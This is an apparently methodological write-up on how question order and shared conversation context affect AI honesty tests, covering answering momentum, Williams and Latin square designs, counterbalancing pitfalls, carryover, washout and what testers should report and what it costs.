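A tester who treats any effect under 2 percentage points as negligible would need about 970 items to have an 80% chance of confirming that the effect is that small. This assumes that the true effect is zero and that responses change as often as in the radiology study. It is roughly twice as many items as the tester needs to detect the 2.7-point effect.

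### What each result would mean

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| More false answers after answered questions than after neutral text or the same questions declined, with less over-abstention | Momentum through a lower threshold |
| More false answers after answered questions, but also more over-abstention and a lower d′ | Weaker discrimination |
| The same rise in false answers after neutral text | An effect of context length |
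| The same rise whether the earlier answerable questions were answered or declined | An inference from the questions, not an effect of answering |
| Fewer false answers after answered questions than after neutral text | Contrast |
| A 90% confidence interval entirely within 2 points of zero | No average effect of practical importance |

To check whether an average near zero comes from opposite effects cancelling out, the tester can compare how much the effect varies across items in the main experiment with how much it varies in the null test. If it varies much more in the main experiment, the earlier answers are probably affecting individual items in opposite directions.

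The experiment should include GPT-4o mini, despite its age. If the model shows no momentum without access to search, the strongest existing evidence may apply only to models that can search.

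## How should honesty tests order their questions?

Asking every question in a fresh context rules out order effects between items, whether or not answering momentum exists. This is the best default for any test that reports a single honesty score, although it can't show how a model behaves in a long chat.

### Contamination or part of the test?

One view is that conversation history contaminates a measurement. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The history shifted the probability of a "no" by about 5 percentage points on average, and by more when the model's verdict was uncertain. Earlier verdicts don't change the quality of the item being judged, so any shift here is an error. Temkit recommends a fresh context for every item.

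Temkit describes the shift as towards the earlier verdicts, but by the formula printed in the paper, the negative average would mean a shift away from them. The scoring program couldn't read about 7% of the replies, and the effect nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about those. Abstention was not an option, so the 5 points are not an estimate of M.

The opposite view is that conversation history is part of what a test should measure. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, analysed 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from a public collection. The user's last message left out some kind of detail given earlier, such as a budget, in 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the public ones. For example, someone might ask for a light laptop, set a limit of $900 and finish with "Which is better?" A tester who sends only that last message isn't testing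 what the user asked for. Tannenbaum didn't measure whether the missing history changes the answers, but recommends recording what history the model had.

Questions in honesty tests usually make sense alone, so a fresh context doesn't change their meaning, though it removes the situation in which a user might ask them. Whether to use one depends on what the tester wants to know. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026), in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, advise researchers to define the effect they want to estimate before choosing a statistical model. A company that runs a search box needs the fresh-context rate, while one that runs a tutoring service also needs the rate in long conversations, preferably ones that resemble its own. If both report the fresh-context rate, their results can be compared.

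### Random and mirrored orders

When items share a context, the simplest method is to shuffle them separately for each conversation and record the seed, the number that lets someone else reproduce the shuffle. One shuffle isn't enough, because it may put all the items of one type first, which mixes up the effect of item type with any drift over the conversation. With two answerable items (A) and two unanswerable ones (U), this happens in two of the six possible orders, AAUU and UUAA, or one time in three on average.

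Mirrored orders balance the positions of answerable (A) and unanswerable (U) items. With two items, half of the conversations use AU and the other half use UA, so each type comes first equally often. With four, the tester can use AUUA and UAAU, in which both types have the same average position. Simple alternation is worse because every unanswerable item in AUAU comes directly after an answerable one.

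With more than two types of item, the tester can use a *Latin square*, a grid in which each type appears once in every row and once in every column. Each row is the order for one conversation, so each type appears once in every position. Four types have 24 possible orders, but a Latin square needs only four, such as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. In this square, however, B comes directly after A in three of the four rows, and A never comes directly after B. If A items influence whatever follows them, they will mostly influence B items.

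### Building a Williams square

Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, solved this problem with squares in which each condition directly follows every other equally often. An even number of conditions needs one square and an odd number needs two. An honesty test could use these four types of item:

- A: a general knowledge question with a well-known answer
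- B: a question about an invented subject
- C: a question with a passage that contains the answer
- D: a question with a passage that doesn't contain the answer

A and C are answerable, and B and D are unanswerable. The first row takes the first letter, the second, the last and then the third, which gives ABDC. Its moves are one step (A to B), two steps (B to D) and three steps (D to C), counting forwards with A following D. Each later row replaces every letter in the row above with the next one.

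| Conversation | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Because the first row uses each step size once, each letter directly follows every other letter exactly once in the square. For example, B comes directly after A in the first conversation, D in the third and C in the fourth. Free software can build larger squares, and R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs* describes a function that does this in the statistics program R.

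Suppose a test has 250 items of each type. The tester groups them into 250 sets, each with one item of every type, and asks each set in all four orders, starting a new conversation each time. Every item comes first in one of its four conversations, which gives a fresh-context response for that item, so the tester doesn't need to collect a baseline separately.

A Williams square balances only which item comes directly before each question. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* explains that in medical trials, if the effect of the previous treatment is negligible, longer-lasting effects usually are too. That assumption is less safe for language models. Temkit found that five one-sided verdicts had the same effect wherever they appeared in a 50-turn history. In the experiment that replaced a model's replies one at a time, a reply's effect also hardly depended on its distance from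 the final request.

Williams also described designs that balance any number of preceding conditions. Four conditions would need 12 orders instead of four. These designs assume that the effects of earlier items add up, which would be wrong if momentum needs an unbroken run.

The square also never puts more than two answerable items in a row. Some researchers avoid repetition on purpose. In *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, participants rated 372 sentences in an order based on a Williams design, with extra rules to prevent the same condition from appearing twice in a row. Those rules make sense for sentence ratings, but in an honesty test they could remove the runs of answerable items that momentum depends on.

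A *strongly balanced* design allows a question type to follow itself. For two types, the orders AUUA, UAAU, AAUU and UUAA contain each of the four possible transitions (AA, AU, UA and UU) three times. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* (Jiang and Chinchilli, 2026) states that such a design makes it possible to estimate a separate carryover effect for each condition. But studying runs of five or ten answers requires conversations built for that purpose.

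### Averaging over orders doesn't restore the fresh-context rate

*Counterbalancing* means presenting items in several planned orders so that position is not tied to item type. This treats every item type fairly, but earlier items still influence later answers. The average across orders combines the model's behaviour after different sequences of earlier items, so its value depends on which sequences the test includes.

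Question order can change the ranking of two models. Suppose Model P answers 24% of unanswerable items whatever comes before them. Model Q answers 20% in a fresh context, 36% directly after an answerable item and 16% directly after an unanswerable one. The table excludes the first item of each shared conversation.

| How the unanswerable items appear | Model P's false-answer rate | Model Q's false-answer rate | Better model |
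|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 24% | 20% | Q |
| Shared context, 20% follow an answerable item | 24% | 20% | Q |
| Shared context, 50% follow an answerable item | 24% | 26% | P |
| Shared context, 80% follow an answerable item | 24% | 32% | P |

In the last row, for example, Q's rate is 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 16% = 32%. Adding easy questions to a shuffled test would make Q look less honest, even if the unanswerable items stayed the same. The second row matches the fresh-context rate only because the two shifts happen to cancel out.

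No single correction would fix such rankings, because models differ in how sensitive they are to question order. A new release or system prompt can also change order effects, so a correction measured on last year's version of Q may be wrong for this year's. Armstrong therefore recommends testing for order effects explicitly.

### When counterbalancing hides a bias

In July 2026, Won, Jang and Kim tested what happens when a model ignores the content of a question. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* compares such a model to a student who always marks the first option without reading the question. If the examiner swaps the options on half of the exam papers, the student chooses each side exactly 50% of the time and appears to have balanced views.

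Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two defensible options and asked for a single letter, A or B. They collected 40 responses to each dilemma, swapping the labels in half of them. If P is the share of responses favouring one side, the index of how decisive a model appears is the average over all dilemmas of

2 × |P − 0.5|

This is 1 if the model always picks the same side and 0 if it picks each side half the time. The researchers also counted how often a model's most common letter stayed the same when the labels were swapped, which they call *position lock*. The table shows five of the models.

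| Model | Index | Dilemmas with position lock | Index with reasoning on | Position lock with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 of 18 | 0.63 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 of 18 | 0.64 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 of 18 | 0.67 | 3 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 of 18 | 0.76 | 1 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 of 18 | not tested | not tested |

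DeepSeek V4 Flash looked almost perfectly neutral, but it chose the letter B in 95% of its responses. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 picked B all 20 times in each order, so its score for that dilemma was exactly 50%. Sonnet's nine locked dilemmas may be due to chance, because a model with no preference between the two sides would give the same most common letter in both orders on about six of the 18 dilemmas.

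Reasoning doesn't fully explain the higher scores. Opus's index rose to 0.66 when the researchers sent requests directly to the model instead of through Anthropic's command-line tool, with reasoning off in both cases. The tool adds its own instructions, so a tester should report both the model's name and how requests reached it.

Averaging over question orders can hide order bias. Suppose a tester asks 100 unanswerable questions twice, once after a question the model answered and once after one it declined. One model answers the same 30 both times. Another answers 60 when they follow an answered question and none when they follow a declined one. Both models have an average false-answer rate of 30%, but order affects only the second.

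Counting changed responses would distinguish these two models, but random variation also causes changes. A model that answers each item 30% of the time, regardless of order, changes its response on 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs. These changes go equally in both directions, while all 60 changes in the second model go the same way. The tester should therefore report how many changes go in each direction.

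Won and colleagues also found that the original scoring program counted abstentions as choices. On one dilemma, Haiku declined to choose in 26 of 40 responses, for example by saying it couldn't reduce the choice to A or B. The program found a letter somewhere in the text and counted it as Haiku's choice, which made Haiku appear position-locked on that dilemma. A similar program in an honesty test would record abstentions as false answers.

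In multiple-choice honesty tests, the position of "I don't know" among the options needs to be rotated separately from question order. Kang also recommends swapping answer labels and checking that responses aren't all near-certain before drawing conclusions about order effects.

### Unequal carryover

Medicine has long faced this problem in *crossover trials*, in which each patient receives two or more treatments in a random order. Part of the first treatment's effect may remain when the second begins. Penn State's *Disadvantages* explains that this carryover biases the comparison of two treatments only if one leaves more than the other, as an active drug might when compared with a placebo.

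Suppose a model in a fresh context answers 90% of answerable items and 20% of unanswerable ones, a difference of 70 points. The tester uses two-item conversations, half with the answerable item first and half with the unanswerable item first. If coming second adds 5 points to both rates, the averages across the two orders are 92.5% and 22.5%, and the difference is still 70. But suppose instead that answering the first item raises the answer rate for a following unanswerable item to 30%, while declining the first item lowers the rate for a following answerable item to 86%. The averages are then 88% and 25%, and the difference falls to 63 points.

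Momentum would produce this second, unequal kind of carryover if answering makes further answers more likely and declining doesn't. Even equal carryover is a problem for an honesty test. A drug trial is mainly used to estimate the difference between treatments, but an honesty test is also used to estimate the false-answer rate itself, so it matters whether that rate is 20% or 22.5%.

Statistical corrections for carryover are unreliable. Researchers used to test for carryover and discard the second period if they found any, but this gives biased results. Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) explain in *CONSORT 2010 statement* that a trial with two treatments and two periods has too little power to detect carryover and can't adjust for it, so investigators have to assume that it's negligible and explain why.

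AI testers have a much better option because they can return a model to its starting state. They can decide in advance to use responses to questions asked first for the main score and later responses to measure carryover. This avoids the bias of the old method because a preliminary test doesn't determine which data they use.

### What would a washout be for a model?

A *washout* is a gap between treatments that lets the first one wear off. In drug trials it often lasts at least five half-lives, by which time about 3% of the drug remains. By contrast, an answer in a language model's context is still there word for word 50 turns later, unless the software removes it. Temkit's result suggests that adding many other turns after the answer may not weaken its effect.

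Neutral text by itself seems to have little effect on later answers. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compared answers to the same final question in a fresh context, after a neutral exchange, and after a full conversation history. For one model, 41 of 46 facts were accessible in a fresh context, 42 after the neutral exchange, and only 16 after the full history. In two other models, the neutral exchange also changed the count by one. But the neutral exchange replaced the history instead of following it, so these results don't show that neutral text can undo the effect of earlier answers.

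A tester could check whether neutral text washes out the effect of earlier questions by placing it between a run of answered items and an unanswerable one. If the false-answer rate stays above the rate in a fresh context, the washout hasn't worked. The same comparison would show whether an instruction to ignore the earlier questions helps. Replacing the history with a summary may not work either, given the results from Wan and colleagues.

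Konigorski and colleagues describe another approach, an *analytic washout*, in which researchers ignore or give less weight to the first measurements after a change of treatment. In an honesty test, researchers would not score the first few items after a change of item type. This would help if the carryover fades quickly, but not if it lasts for the rest of the conversation, and only a new conversation would remove it completely.

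### Examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can influence every test item, even when each item has a fresh context, so they should include both answered and declined questions. The order of the examples should also vary, unlike in the radiology study, where the declined example always came last.

The Williams square also works here. If A and C are answered examples and B and D are declined ones, each example comes last in one of the four orders, so half of the prompts end with an answer and half with an abstention. The tester can assign the four orders to test items at random, which requires no extra calls.

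Balanced examples can still bias a model. If half of the examples are declined, a model may infer that half of the test is unanswerable, and decline too often when only 10% is. Even one declined example raised over-abstention in the radiology study. Testers should also report results without any examples, using the same instructions. This doubles the number of calls, but testers need it to measure the examples' effect.

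### What to report and what it costs

Crossover trials show how easily researchers leave out this information. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, examined 83 trials of treatments for glaucoma and raised eye pressure. Only 41% reported a washout, another 16% explained why they didn't need one, and 14% discussed carryover. An honesty test should report:

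- whether each item had a fresh or shared context, and for shared contexts, how many items there were and who wrote the earlier replies
- the system prompt, any examples and how requests reached the model
- the method of ordering, the random seeds and the full order of every conversation
- the false-answer and over-abstention rates at each position
- the same two rates by the type of the preceding item, and by whether the model answered it
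- each model's shared-context rates minus its fresh-context rates on the same items, with confidence intervals

For the last of these, a difference is easier to interpret than a ratio. Khadangi and colleagues divided their results in reset conversations by those in continuous ones, which suited a count of themes. But a false-answer rate that rises from 1% to 2% gives the same ratio as one that rises from 20% to 40%, even though the second is a much larger practical problem.

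The table gives the cost for a test of 1,000 items in sets of four, with one response per item in each order and no examples in the prompt.

| Plan | Model calls | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh contexts only | 1,000 | 0 |
| Four Williams orders for 200 items, fresh contexts for the rest | 1,600 | 600 |
| Fresh contexts, plus one shared order for each set | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Four Williams orders for all items | 4,000 | 3,000 |

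The fourth plan needs no separate fresh-context run, because every item comes first once. The second plan takes little compute, but with about 100 unanswerable items it would detect only a large gap. Collecting five responses instead of one multiplies all these figures by five.

Costs rise faster when a test includes long conversations. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* used 11,382 calls to compare two kinds of history on 48 tasks with three models, or about 79 calls per task for each model. The models had to respond at every turn, and the researchers also collected repeated samples and reworded versions. Calls also get larger as conversations get longer. A request carries an average of 1.5 earlier exchanges in a four-item conversation and 499.5 in a 1,000-item one.
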